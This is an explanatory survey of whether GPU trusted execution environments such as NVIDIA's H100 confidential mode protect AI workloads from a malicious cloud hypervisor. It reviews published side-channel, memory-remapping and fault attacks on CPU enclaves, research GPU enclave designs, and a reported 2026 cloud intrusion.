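# Can GPU trusted execution environments protect AI accelerators from a malicious hypervisor? Which attacks on CPU enclaves carry over

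## What a GPU enclave is meant to protect, and from whom

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. AI developers train and run their models on GPUs, and many rent them from a cloud provider. The provider runs a hypervisor on the rented server. This software creates virtual machines (VMs), which behave like separate computers, and divides the server's memory, processor time and devices among them. Each customer gets a VM. The host is the server, the hypervisor and everything else the provider controls.

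Ordinarily the customer has to trust the host completely. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area of a computer whose code and data the host should be unable to read or alter, even if the operator is dishonest or an intruder has taken over the hypervisor. Intel's SGX, an early commercial example, protects part of a single program, called an enclave. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole VM, called a confidential VM. All of these covered only the CPU, while most AI work ran on the GPU. Researchers proposed designs for GPU TEEs from 2018 onwards, and NVIDIA released the first commercial one with its H100 accelerator in 2023. NVIDIA calls this GPU confidential computing, and people also loosely call it a GPU enclave.

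Protection against a malicious hypervisor depends on both the GPU and the CPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) points out that NVIDIA's system needs a confidential VM on the CPU. Researchers had been attacking CPU TEEs from the host's side for years before the H100 arrived, so much of the protection depends on which of those attacks carry over.

### One AI job on an ordinary server

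Suppose a hospital rents a VM with one GPU and uses a language model to summarise patient notes. Before the first request, software in the VM loads the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that largely determine what the model does. It copies them from disk into the VM's memory, then over a connection called PCIe into the GPU's memory, where they stay.

Then a doctor sends a prompt. It arrives over the network under TLS, the encryption that also secures web pages, and the software in the VM decrypts it and turns it into a series of numbers. The prompt is now unencrypted in the VM's memory. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read all of that memory because it keeps the tables that translate the VM's memory addresses into locations in the physical memory chips. It can copy the prompt, the weights, or the key that decrypts the next prompt. It can also change a line of the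 notes or a few weights, and the software in the VM would keep running with the altered values.

Data then crosses PCIe, the standard link between a CPU and its attached devices. NVIDIA's driver, the software that operates the GPU, prepares a list of commands, and the GPU fetches the data itself through direct memory access (DMA). DMA lets a device read and write main memory without the CPU handling each piece. The hypervisor controls which parts of memory the GPU can reach, and anyone with the right equipment on the link can record the traffic.

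In 2020, Hu and colleagues presented DeepSniffer, which inferred a neural network's layer structure from the pattern of its memory and bus traffic. In 2021, Zhu and colleagues presented the Hermes attack, which rebuilt whole models, including their weights, from PCIe traffic. Both attacks were on GPUs without a confidential mode. Encryption now covers the memory bus and the PCIe link when the protections are on, and Gu and colleagues judge that this makes such analysis "more challenging". Their caution seems right, since encryption hides a message's content but does not by itself hide its size or timing.

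The GPU computes the summary from the prompt and the model weights in its memory, then sends it back to the VM by the same route. Without a confidential mode, the host can also access GPU memory through the windows that the GPU exposes over PCIe. The hospital's data are then exposed to the host in the VM's memory, on the PCIe link and in the GPU.

### The same job in confidential mode

A confidential VM closes the first of these gaps with memory encryption. The CPU assigns each confidential VM its own temporary key, and an encryption engine in the CPU's on-chip memory controller encrypts data on the way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. Programs inside the VM need no changes. The CPU also tracks which memory pages belong to the VM, so the hypervisor cannot simply map them for itself or give them to another customer.

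This protection covers only the CPU and its private memory. Network cards and disks lie outside it, so the CPU denies them DMA into the VM's private pages. The usual workaround is a staging buffer in unprotected shared memory. Software in the VM encrypts the data and copies it into the buffer, and the device reads it from there. This is enough for a disk or a network card, which only has to store or carry the data, but a GPU needs plaintext to compute on. The TEE is therefore extended to the GPU so that some part of the GPU can decrypt the data without the host being able to see into that part.

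In NVIDIA's design, the driver inside the confidential VM and a small processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret at start-up and derive their session keys from it. The driver encrypts the hospital's weights and prompts and places them in the staging buffer. The GPU fetches the encrypted copy by DMA, checks that nobody has altered it, decrypts it, and puts it in the compute protected region, the part of GPU memory that the host cannot reach in confidential mode. Answers leave the GPU encrypted. Data in the protected region are in plaintext, guarded by a block on outside access and by the memory's location inside the same sealed package as the GPU.

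Besides weights and prompts, the traffic that Gu and colleagues list includes remote calls to the GPU's firmware, automatic movement of memory pages between CPU and GPU, memory wiping, fault reports, and the commands that start each calculation. NVIDIA added the protection to an existing system and wanted old programs to keep working, so this traffic travels by separate routes with different formats, and each route needs its own safeguards.

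### What the hypervisor still has to do

The server still needs a hypervisor to divide its resources, and a confidential VM still depends on the host for four services, each of which a hostile host could use in an attack.

The hypervisor's most basic power is its control over memory. It chooses which physical pages a confidential VM receives and can reclaim them later. The CPU checks ownership, but the host still influences where the data are stored, and on some systems it can read them in encrypted form. Patterns in the encrypted data might then reveal secrets without any decryption, which researchers call a ciphertext side channel. An attacker might also be able to give the VM an old copy of its own data, correctly encrypted but out of date. A system that prevents this guarantees freshness, which basic memory encryption does not.

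The hypervisor also delivers interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause its current work to handle an event, such as a disk finishing a read. A VM's operating system normally treats these signals as genuine, but a hostile hypervisor could send one for an event that never happened. The damage from this attack, called interrupt injection, depends on how the software in the VM responds.

The host also controls processor time. Because it schedules the VMs that share a server, it can pause any of them at a moment of its choosing. In single-stepping, the host stops the protected code after almost every instruction and observes the traces left in hardware that both of them share. The concern is how much these observations reveal about the program's data.

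Lastly, the hypervisor assigns devices, so the confidential VM receives its GPU from the host. Gu and colleagues write that, before handing over the GPU, a hostile host may install different firmware on it, move it from one confidential VM to another, detach and reattach it, or change its settings through the separate small computer that administrators use for remote maintenance. The VM therefore has to check that the GPU is genuine and has its protections switched on.

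These questions also arise on the GPU, which has its own memory allocation, fault signals and work scheduling. NVIDIA's firmware manages much of this.

### Attestation and the trusted computing base

Attestation produces a signed report that lets a remote customer check which hardware and firmware they are dealing with. As the chip starts, it records a measurement of each critical component, a short mathematical fingerprint that changes if the component changes. It then signs the list with a key that traces back to a secret fixed in the silicon at the factory. The customer, or a service acting for the customer, checks that the signature comes from a genuine device that the manufacturer has not revoked, and compares the fingerprints with the manufacturer's published reference values. The hospital needs a report from both the CPU that runs the confidential VM and the GPU, and it should release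 no patient data until both reports pass.

A valid attestation report identifies the firmware version but doesn't show that the version is free of flaws. Its signature can be trusted only if the signing key has stayed secret, which is why attacks that forge attestation reports have drawn so much attention in the last two years.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. TEEs are designed to keep it small, but for GPU confidential computing it includes the CPU and its security firmware, the whole operating system inside the confidential VM, NVIDIA's driver, and the GPU with several embedded processors and the firmware on each. Outsiders can inspect only some of this. NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel driver, but most of the GPU's side remains closed, so Gu and colleagues had to infer what the internal components do by intercepting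 messages between them and reading patents.

They also point out that the GPU's security depends on the confidential VM, which holds all the sensitive code and data before they go to the GPU and has full authority to configure it. An attacker who breaks into the VM therefore does not need a separate attack on the GPU. This means an attack that exploits a flaw in AMD's or Intel's protections can carry over to AI accelerators unchanged, provided it works against confidential VMs and the customer's machine is unpatched.

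### The threat model

NVIDIA's threat model, meaning its assumptions about what an attacker can do, allows for a strong attacker in most respects. NVIDIA adopts the assumptions behind AMD's and Intel's confidential VMs, under which the attacker may control the firmware that starts the server, the host's operating system, the hypervisor and the attached devices, and may have physical access to the machine. It also assumes the attacker may control the GPU's traffic and firmware.

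Denial of service is one of two things outside the enclave's protection. The host can switch the server off, starve the VM of processor time or take the GPU away, and encryption can't prevent this. The customer is promised that the job's data will stay secret and its results unaltered if it runs, but not that it will run.

The other exclusion is a large class of physical attacks. Gu and colleagues put out of scope the opening of a chip package to probe the wiring or memory inside, and argue that the dense layers of a modern GPU make this difficult and likely to destroy the chip. CPU vendors also exclude many physical attacks. This is reasonable for a vendor, but the exact boundary is unclear. The threat model includes an attacker with physical access to the server who tampers with the PCIe link, but excludes "sophisticated" physical attacks. An interposer, a small circuit inserted between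 a memory module and its slot, falls somewhere between the two. Attacks in this middle area have produced some of the most damaging results since 2024.

### The dishonest operator and the intruder

A malicious hypervisor may be controlled by a dishonest operator or an outside intruder. A dishonest operator owns the machine and can open the case, attach equipment, spend months on an attack, postpone security updates, and choose which server a customer is assigned to. An intruder who has broken into the hypervisor has the same powers in software but usually no physical access, and has to work quickly because the operator may notice.

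A recent intrusion at NHN Cloud, a large South Korean provider, shows one route an attacker can take. In a notice dated 6 December 2026 (some Korean coverage says the 7th), the company disclosed that outsiders had gained access and installed malware. The first attempt came at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November, at its AI data centre in Gwangju. According to 이 (2026), *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹…“피해 규모 조사 중”*, in the Korean newspaper Herald Business, the attackers exploited a flaw in NVIDIA's GPU driver to get into a container, a lighter form of isolation in which programs share one operating system. NHN Cloud then found traces of communication between some customers' virtual servers on the breached hypervisor and outside addresses. It had not confirmed any leak of personal data at that point.

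The accounts differ on how much access the attackers gained through the driver flaws. According to 钛媒体's *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞*, a short Chinese item based on state television, the flaws gave the attackers access to the hypervisor. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) lists containers and a hypervisor among the breached systems, and says NHN Cloud has not disclosed which flaws the attackers used. Five serious bugs in NVIDIA's display driver had become public on 30 September, but nobody outside the investigation knows whether the attackers used them.

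A confidential VM should be most effective against an intruder in that position, who has full control of the host's software but no physical access. It is not public whether any of the affected customers used confidential VMs, so the incident is evidence that the threat is real but does not test the defence. The incident also matters for the trusted computing base, because in confidential mode the NVIDIA driver that handles the customer's data runs inside the confidential VM. A driver flaw on the host should then no longer expose the customer's plaintext, but the hardware cannot protect against a flaw in the customer's own copy of the driver.

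### What is at stake for AI

Model weights are the most obvious target. A developer may spend a great deal of money to produce them, yet they are an ordinary file. A thief who copies it once has the model permanently and can retrain it to remove any restrictions the developer built in. Keeping prompts secret matters to other people, such as a hospital's patients or a law firm's clients, who may never have heard of the cloud provider. Secrecy also makes some joint projects possible. Gu and colleagues mention training in which several parties who do not trust one another pool their data without seeing one another's share.

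Integrity gets less attention than secrecy but may matter as much. An attacker who can alter the data or weights during training can change how the finished model behaves wherever it is used. Altering a running model lets an attacker falsify its answers for just one customer, which would be harder to notice.

AI governance researchers have also proposed using GPU enclaves to verify commitments about AI training. A company might promise a regulator, or one government another, that its chips will run only certain kinds of training or stay below an agreed amount of computation. A GPU with attestation could sign a statement about the code it ran, which an inspector could check without seeing the weights. Here the potential attacker is the hardware's owner, possibly a state, with unlimited physical access to the machine. A cloud customer might reasonably accept a vendor's exclusion of physical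 attacks on the assumption that a large provider has little to gain from taking its own servers apart, but an inspector could not assume this about the owner.

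## Up to 2022: how a hostile host attacked CPU enclaves

Intel began selling processors with SGX in 2015, seven years before NVIDIA announced the H100. According to Wang and Oswald's *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), SGX's threat model assumes that an attacker who controls the host can also launch, pause or destroy an enclave at will. Most of the attacks that followed used the host's ordinary powers and did not break the encryption.

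### Watching which pages a program touches

An operating system manages memory in pages, usually of 4 KB, and can take a page away from a program when memory runs short. If the program then tries to access the missing page, the processor stops it and reports a page fault, and the operating system brings the page back. SGX left this job to the host. The processor checks that each enclave page returns to its proper place, and the host cannot read the page's contents, but it learns which page the program tried to access.

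In 2015, *Controlled-Channel Attacks*, by Xu, Cui and Peinado, showed that a host can learn an enclave's secrets from the memory pages it accesses. For example, a medical program might call one routine for a positive test result and another, on a different page, for a negative one. A host that withdraws access to both pages sees which one the program tries to access, and so learns the result. Real programs pack many routines onto one page, but the order in which a program visits its pages usually identifies the routine, and a sequence of two or three pages was typically enough.

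The team fed *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, all 39,719 words, to font-drawing software inside a protected environment and rebuilt the book from the record of page faults. They ran the test ten times on each of two research systems, Haven and InkTag, and every recovered file matched the original exactly. They also recovered nearly nine in ten words from a spell checker and recognisable outlines of photographs from an image decoder. Older side-channel attacks had to average out noise over many runs, which mostly limited them to stealing cryptographic keys, but this attack needed only one run.

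The attack slowed the victim down. Drawing the book took 19.3 seconds on Haven instead of 5.16, and on InkTag the program ran about 32 times slower. Xu and colleagues argued that the delay on Haven for a screenful of text, about a third of a second, could pass for ordinary cloud noise. Neither system ran on an SGX chip, which Intel had not yet shipped, but later researchers used the same channel against real enclaves.

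The designers of these systems had assumed that hiding a page's contents was enough. Intel wrote in its developer reference that SGX "is not designed to handle side channel attacks or reverse engineering" and left that protection to enclave developers (quoted in *AEX-Notify*, Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2023). In practice this means writing constant-time code, whose running time and memory accesses do not depend on secret data. Constable and colleagues, several of whom work at Intel, concede that such code is hard to write at scale and that few people outside cryptography write it. Researchers have proposed many defences since 2015, some of which suppress page faults, but the host can still track page use by reading marks that the processor leaves in the page tables whenever a program uses a page.

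### Moving pages the host cannot read

AMD released its first confidential VMs in 2017 as SEV, the forerunner of SEV-SNP. SEV encrypted a VM's memory but did not check whether anyone had altered or rearranged it. It did mix each block's physical address into the encryption, so that a block copied to another address would decrypt to nonsense. *Secure Encrypted Virtualization is Unsecure* (2017) worked out the mixing method and described an attack that gained administrator rights inside a VM in tens of seconds. SEV servers were not yet on the market, so the test ran in a simulation on an AMD Ryzen machine. Starting with its second-generation EPYC server processors, AMD also mixed in a random value that changes at every boot.

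*SEVered* (Morbitzer, Huber and colleagues, 2018) left the encrypted data where it was, so the attack required no knowledge of the mixing. It changed the hypervisor's table of where the VM's pages lie. When the VM's web server tried to read a memory page holding part of its public website, it got a different page of the VM's memory. The processor decrypted that page as usual because the request came from inside the VM, and the web server sent the contents to whoever had requested the website.

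The hypervisor first had to find the page that held the public file. It repeatedly requested the file while watching page accesses, much as Xu and colleagues had done. With two common web servers this took at most about 23 seconds, even when other visitors were making 50 requests a second. On a server with a first-generation EPYC processor, the team then extracted all 2 GB of a VM's memory without crashing it. The rate through a web server was 79.4 KB per second, at which 2 GB takes a little over seven hours. Morbitzer and colleagues called this a worst case, since a larger public file would have carried more data per request, and an attacker who wanted only the server's private key could have stopped much earlier.

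SEV's design assumed that a hypervisor could do nothing useful with a page it couldn't read. Morbitzer and colleagues thought that software could not fix this weakness and AMD would have to change the hardware. They pointed out that AMD's upcoming SEV-ES extension, which encrypted the VM's processor registers, would not help. They suggested tying each page's contents to the address where the VM expects to find it, with a number that changes over time to detect old copies.

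AMD fixed this with SEV-SNP, which checks that each page is mapped to the correct address and blocks the hypervisor from overwriting it. SEV-SNP requires a third-generation EPYC processor or newer. The confidential VM paired with an H100 uses SEV-SNP or TDX, so the original SEVered attack does not work against it.

### A worked example: equal values and old values

SEV encrypts memory deterministically, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, as AMD (2022) notes in its guidance for software developers. SEV uses AES on 16-byte blocks, but a toy version with two-digit numbers shows the consequence.

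Suppose the secret rule multiplies the value by 37, adds 11 times the address, adds 58, and keeps the last two digits. At address 4, the value 0 becomes 02 (0 + 44 + 58 = 102) and the value 1 becomes 39 (37 + 44 + 58 = 139). At address 5, the same values become 13 and 50, because the result depends on the address. In this example, a hospital's VM stores each patient's test result in turn at address 4, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The last column also adds 29 times a counter that goes up by one at every write.

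| Patient | Value stored | Ciphertext the host sees | Ciphertext with a write counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 39 | 68 |
| 2 | 0 | 02 | 60 |
| 3 | 0 | 02 | 89 |
| 4 | 1 | 39 | 55 |
| 5 | 0 | 02 | 47 |

Without knowing the rule, the host can still tell from the third column that patients 1 and 4 had one result and patients 2, 3 and 5 had the other. If it also knows that the VM clears this address to zero at start-up, and it saw 02 there then, it can read all five results. With the counter, no ciphertext repeats, so the host learns nothing by comparing ciphertexts.

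The toy cipher also shows why freshness matters. Suppose address 6 holds a drug dose of 40 mg, which the rule encrypts to 04. A doctor corrects the dose to 10 mg, and the ciphertext becomes 94. If the host saved the old 04 and writes it back, the VM decrypts it to 40, a valid number with no sign that it is out of date. Copying the 04 to address 9 instead would give 31, which nobody ever stored. Mixing in the address therefore stops an attacker from moving data to another address, but not from restoring old data at the same address.

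A checksum stored beside the data would not prevent replay by itself, because the host could restore the old checksum along with the old data. The processor needs either a version counter that the host cannot reach or a way to stop the host from writing at all. The first SGX chips kept such counters for a small protected area, and Morbitzer and colleagues expected the same approach to need too much chip area for whole VMs. SEV-SNP stops the host from writing, which AMD says protects against replay. Intel dropped the counters when it enlarged SGX's protected memory on servers. In a doctoral thesis, Wilke describes a general trend towards deterministic encryption without integrity or freshness protection. Under that design, only the access rules keep the host's software from replaying data. Attacks on the memory hardware, published from 2024 on, targeted those rules.

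### Reading secrets from ciphertext that changes

SEV-SNP barred the hypervisor from writing to a VM's memory but still let it read the ciphertext. *CIPHERLEAKS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed how to exploit this. Whenever a VM pauses, the processor saves its registers, which hold the values it is working on, in a reserved page. Each register always goes to the same address. By pausing the VM repeatedly and comparing ciphertexts, as in the third column of the table, the team recovered private keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library.

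The result was more serious because the OpenSSL routines it targeted, for RSA and ECDSA, two common kinds of digital signature, were already constant-time, as vendors ask enclave developers to make their code. Constant-time code hides where in memory a program reads and how long it takes, but not whether a stored value has changed.

AMD rated the problem medium severity and listed the first three generations of EPYC as affected. Its fix scrambles the saved registers with a value that changes at every pause, which is the counter idea from the table. The fix requires SEV-SNP, so owners of the first two generations received only general advice on good practice. The fix also covers only the register page. In *A Systematic Look at Ciphertext Side Channels on AMD SEV-SNP* (2022), Li, Wilke and colleagues found that any page could leak in the same way, including the operating system's data and the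 working memory of ordinary programs.

AMD's 2022 guidance left the rest of the work to programmers, recommending that they pad short secrets with a random number or a counter, mask larger ones, or write each new result to a different address. This is feasible for a cryptography library with a few sensitive routines, but much harder for the millions of lines of code in a confidential VM's operating system and AI software.

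AMD's Zen 5 processors offer a hardware defence called Ciphertext Hiding. In September 2025 Christopherson (2025) asked the maintainers of Linux's virtualisation software to accept support for it. According to the Linux kernel's description of the change, a host that reads a protected VM's memory gets a constant filler value. The feature is optional, so customers depend on the operator to switch it on. Wilke notes that Intel blocked software from making such reads in SGX and TDX from the start. On AMD systems without Ciphertext Hiding, the channel stays open. *Relocate-Vote*, a later attack, has the hypervisor move a VM's pages to compare values stored at different addresses.

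### Interrupting a program after every instruction

Many leaks are too faint to use if the host sees only their sum over a long computation. For example, a routine might go through a 256-bit key and execute 12 instructions for each 1 and 11 for each 0. Timing the whole run reveals, at best, the number of ones in the key, and random delays blur even that. If the host can stop the program after each instruction and note which memory page it is on, it can count the instructions for each bit and read off the key in order.

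The host can set a timer to interrupt the enclave, take a measurement, and then let the enclave continue. SGX encrypts and clears the registers at each stop so that the host can't read them, but SGX's designers had not planned for a host that could stop a commercial enclave at every step.

Van Bulck, Piessens and Strackx (2017) released SGX-Step, an open-source tool for doing this. In its first evaluation, on test enclaves of several hundred thousand instructions, over 97% of the interrupts let the enclave advance by exactly one instruction. The rest arrived too early for it to make any progress, and none let it advance by more than one. Later versions could recognise the early interrupts and discard them, leaving an error-free record. According to Constable and colleagues, researchers have used SGX-Step in a long series of attacks. One of these, CopyCat, counted instructions between page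 accesses and extracted complete keys from several popular cryptography libraries. Another, Nemesis, measured how long each instruction delayed the interrupt, which hints at the kind of instruction and sometimes at the data it handled.

Six years later, Intel responded with AEX-Notify. Constable and colleagues designed it after concluding that a hardware change alone could not stop single-stepping. With AEX-Notify, the processor notifies an enclave that it was interrupted, and a short handler inside the enclave then loads whatever the next instruction will need. The instruction finishes so quickly that the host's next interrupt is unlikely to land on it. The handler could protect 98.0% of the instructions in 106 programs that the team checked.

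AEX-Notify held against exact stepping, but *AEX-NStep* (Dutly, Groschupp and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could still use statistical methods to count instructions in enclaves that had it switched on.

Confidential VMs have the same weakness in principle. Cybernetica's *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (2025) lists TDXdown, a single-stepping attack on TDX, among the newer results. A hostile hypervisor can also send a VM false interrupts. SEV-SNP lets a VM restrict which interrupts the hypervisor may deliver, but the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) acknowledges that the hardware cannot stop it from delaying them.

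### Caches and transient execution

Memory encryption does not cover data inside the processor, and the enclave shares that chip with any other software the host runs. The most useful shared part for an attacker is the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. An attacker fills part of the cache, lets the enclave run, and checks which of those entries the enclave has pushed out. A cache entry is 64 bytes long, so this tracks the enclave's memory accesses 64 times more finely than watching 4 KB pages.

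Cache attacks are about eight years older than SGX, but a hostile host can carry them out with far less noise because it controls what else runs on the machine and when the enclave pauses. *Software Grand Exposure* (Brasser, Müller and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated cache attacks on SGX and found that no known defence eliminated them. Intel also left developers to defend against these attacks. As with page accesses, the damage depends on the victim's code, and well-written constant-time code resists them.

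Foreshadow, which two research teams discovered independently and Intel disclosed in August 2018, did not depend on the victim's code. Processors save time by starting on instructions before they have finished checking whether the program may execute them. If the check fails, the processor discards the result. This discarded work is called transient execution, and it can leave traces in the cache that a cache attack can detect. Foreshadow used it to read enclave data in plaintext from the processor's innermost cache. This broke Intel's assumption that the processor would always enforce the boundary around an enclave.

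The researchers extracted the private key that a machine uses to sign its attestation reports, so an attacker could forge them. SGX reports were designed to hide which machine had signed them, so a single leaked key cast doubt on all of them. Intel updated its processors' microcode (their low-level instructions) to clear that cache when an enclave stops running. It also issued new attestation keys to patched machines and fixed the flaw in later chips.

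More leaks of the same family followed. In November 2019 Intel patched one called TSX Asynchronous Abort. *SGAxe*, published in 2020, reports that the fix was insufficient. An attack named CacheOut used the same flaw to take data out of SGX, and the SGAxe team then extracted attestation keys again. Each flaw had a fix, and attestation lets customers refuse a machine that lacks it, but they had no protection between a flaw's discovery and its repair. These flaws also matter for confidential VMs on Intel processors, because TDX relies on an SGX enclave to sign its attestation reports.

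### Making the processor miscalculate

The last group of attacks interferes with the computation. A processor needs a certain voltage to work correctly at a given speed, and Intel let privileged software adjust that voltage to save power. In December 2019 Murdock and colleagues published Plundervolt, in which a hostile host briefly lowered the voltage while an enclave was running. Some multiplications and encryption steps inside the enclave gave wrong results. The team recovered RSA and AES keys by comparing faulty results with correct ones, and also caused errors that made otherwise sound code write to the wrong place in memory.

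SGX protected an enclave's data from being read or altered from outside, but it assumed that the processor's arithmetic was reliable. Constant-time code does not protect against arithmetic errors. Intel released updates that lock the software interface for changing the voltage, and it added the state of the lock to the attestation report so that a remote customer could refuse a machine where the interface was still open.

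In 2021 Chen and colleagues showed with VoltPillager that Intel's fix for Plundervolt blocked only voltage changes made through software. The processor tells a separate regulator chip on the motherboard what voltage to supply. The team attached a small, cheap device to that connection, sent their own commands, and reproduced Plundervolt's faults on machines with the fix. Intel replied that opening the case and tampering with the hardware was outside SGX's threat model, and it did not plan a repair.

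That exclusion leaves customers exposed to a dishonest operator, and on some server motherboards the attack did not even require physical access. PMFault, which Chen and Oswald published in 2023 and Cybernetica has since added to its list, reached the voltage regulator on these boards through the remote-maintenance chip, so an intruder who controlled the host's software could once again cause faults in an enclave.

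## 2018 to 2023: research designs for GPU enclaves and why they were hard to test

SGX protected only the CPU side of a program, so a program that used a GPU had to send its data through the host operating system's driver, which had complete control of the card. A hostile host could read the GPU's memory, change the program the GPU was about to run, or map one customer's memory pages into another customer's address space.

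Gu and colleagues trace research on GPU enclaves back to Graviton, which added the missing protection by changing the GPU, and HIX, which added it by changing the path between the GPU and the CPU.

### Graviton: taking control away from the driver

*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) proposed changing the GPU's command processor, which receives the driver's commands and passes them to the rest of the chip. The design left the computing cores and memory controller unchanged, since extra security checks there could slow down everything the GPU does.

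On an ordinary GPU, the driver decides where each piece of data goes and records this in the GPU's page tables. Under Graviton, the driver still chooses the location, but only the command processor can write to the page tables of a protected job. The command processor keeps a list of who owns each 4 KB page, in a part of GPU memory that neither the host nor any program on the GPU can reach. It will not map one customer's page for another customer, or release a page without its owner's authorisation. The design also requires each page to be wiped before it passes to a new owner, and it blocks the host from reading protected pages over PCIe. On a GPU with 6 GB of memory, the list would take up 12 MB, or about 0.2% of the total.

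These rules would also stop a GPU version of SEVered, the attack that swapped a VM's pages, because the host could not change a mapping once the customer's software had accepted it.

The customer's software runs in a CPU enclave and starts by sending the GPU a public key. The GPU's command processor creates an encryption key and returns it in a form that only the enclave can read, along with an attestation report that covers the firmware version and shows whether debugging is on. It then accepts only commands encrypted with the new key, and uses a counter to detect any that the host has dropped, reordered or replayed. Data pass through the host's memory encrypted, and a small program on the GPU checks and decrypts them.

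The driver can still order the command processor to destroy a protected job without the customer's permission, so that the host can free the GPU if the customer's software crashes. The command processor wipes the job's data first, so a hostile host could use this to stop a job but not to steal its data.

Volos and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls all the host's software, including the driver, and can record traffic on the PCIe link. They trusted the CPU and GPU packages and their firmware. They relied on the sealed package to protect the GPU's memory because encrypting and checking the data there would have used too much capacity and bandwidth. NVIDIA later relied on the package in the same way for the H100. The team treated side channels as out of scope and called efficient defences against them an open problem.

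### HIX: an unmodified GPU on a locked path

*Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) proposed changes to the CPU and the PCIe connection but not to the GPU. Its design, HIX, could therefore work with existing cards and, in principle, with other accelerators.

HIX moves the critical parts of the GPU driver from the operating system into a dedicated SGX enclave. New CPU instructions tie this enclave to one GPU. Whenever software tries to access the GPU through its PCIe windows, the CPU checks that the request comes from this enclave and uses the addresses the enclave registered at start-up. The PCIe controller blocks later changes to the routing, so the host cannot divert traffic to a device that imitates the GPU. The enclave then checks the GPU's start-up firmware and resets the card to remove any malicious program.

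As in Graviton, data is encrypted when it passes through the host's memory. If the host kills the enclave, the GPU stays locked until the whole machine restarts, which clears the card's memory.

HIX's security argument assumes that nobody physically attacks the CPU or the GPU and that SGX works as specified. The second assumption was already doubtful when HIX appeared in April 2019, since Intel had disclosed the Foreshadow attack on SGX eight months earlier. HIX would have been especially exposed to such a flaw because a single enclave manages the GPU for all its customers and holds their keys.

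HIX also gives weaker protection than Graviton against anyone who can open the server. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that special equipment could inject false messages into the PCIe link, and that physical access to the GPU's memory would expose the data there. HIX might have stopped an intruder who controlled the host's software, but a dishonest operator with access to the hardware could have bypassed it.

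Neither HIX nor Graviton protected direct traffic between GPUs, which became a serious gap as AI models grew too large for a single card.

### Telekine: what the host learns from timing

The designers of both systems had left side channels out of scope. In *Telekine*, Hunt, Jia and colleagues (2020) measured what a host could learn from one such channel, the time each piece of GPU work takes.

A GPU runs a neural network as a series of small programs, roughly one per layer, and signals the CPU when each one finishes. Encryption does not hide these signals. The host cannot easily pause a GPU program after every instruction, the way SGX-Step pauses a CPU program, but the signals let it time each layer without interfering.

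The team ran ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, on pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. They then trained a second model to guess a picture's category from ResNet50's layer timings alone. An attacker could train such a model on their own pictures, without the victim's.

| Possible categories | Correct guesses from layer timings | Correct by chance |
|---|---|---|
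| 2 | 78% | 50% |
| 3 | 55% | 33% |
| 4 | 42% | 25% |

With 30 categories, the timing model still did more than 1.9 times as well as chance. The total running time was almost useless, so the information came from the timing of individual layers. Processing pictures in batches of 32 didn't hide their categories either. With four categories, the timing model identified a batch's main category 65% of the time when all the pictures belonged to it, and 50% of the time when four-fifths did.

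Hunt and colleagues suspected that the GPU multiplies by zero faster than by other numbers, so that a layer's running time depends on which features the picture contains. To test this, they set all the network's weights to zero, which makes the work nearly the same for every picture, and the accuracy fell close to chance.

The experiment used AMD GPUs, and preliminary tests suggested that this attack was much weaker on NVIDIA's. The attacker could only choose the picture's category from a short list, not recover the picture itself. Even so, 78% accuracy would be a serious leak if the hospital's scans had only two likely diagnoses. No GPU enclave existed, so the team ran the attack on an ordinary GPU. For convenience, they also recorded the timings in the GPU's software library instead of in the operating system, where a hostile host would see them.

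Their defence, Telekine, moves the customer's application and the GPU's software library off the cloud server and onto the customer's own computer. The server's CPU only passes encrypted messages between that computer and the GPU. The customer's computer sends commands and data at a fixed rate and in fixed sizes, adding dummy messages when there is nothing to send. In one configuration it sends 1 MB and receives 1 MB every 30 milliseconds, which uses 533 megabits per second whether the GPU is busy or idle.

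Training three image networks over a simulated long-distance connection took 10% to 22% longer than on an unprotected local GPU. Short jobs slowed down much more, with ResNet taking 273 milliseconds instead of 20 to classify a single picture. For batches of 64 pictures sent between Austin and Dallas, the extra delay was at most 8%. The fixed schedule still reveals roughly what kind of job is running, unless the customer accepts a slower, more general schedule.

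Telekine also needs GPU features that Graviton did not provide. The GPU would have to hide when its programs finish, accept dummy programs, switch off its performance counters, and avoid timing leaks between customers, most simply by serving only one customer at a time. Hunt and colleagues considered these changes easier than building the enclave itself, but only a GPU manufacturer could make them.

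### Working with existing hardware

By 2023 several teams were trying to protect GPU work without waiting for manufacturers. An ordinary GPU had no secret key for signing an attestation report, so *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) relied on timing instead. An SGX enclave sends a random challenge to a program that occupies the whole GPU and computes a checksum of its own code. If an attacker changes the program, the checksum comes out wrong or arrives late.

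On an NVIDIA A100, the genuine program took 0.4941 seconds on average, and Ivanov and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.4964. Adding a single useless instruction raised the average to 0.4977, and even the fastest altered run exceeded the cut-off. The method works only if nobody finds a faster way to compute the checksum and the enclave knows the exact GPU model and clock speed. The team therefore claimed protection only against remote attackers who change software, and they trusted the GPU's firmware.

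*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) analyses a GPU program's machine code before the program runs and tries to prove that it can never access memory outside its permitted area. If the analysis cannot prove that a memory access is safe, the developer has to add a check that runs with the program. This works well because most GPU programs access memory in regular patterns. Two small monitors, one in the customer's confidential VM and one beneath the driver in a separate VM, control all contact with the GPU, so the customer does not need to trust the driver. The code that customers did have to trust was 18 times smaller than in a Linux-based system, and two language models, BERT and NanoGPT, ran only about 2% slower.

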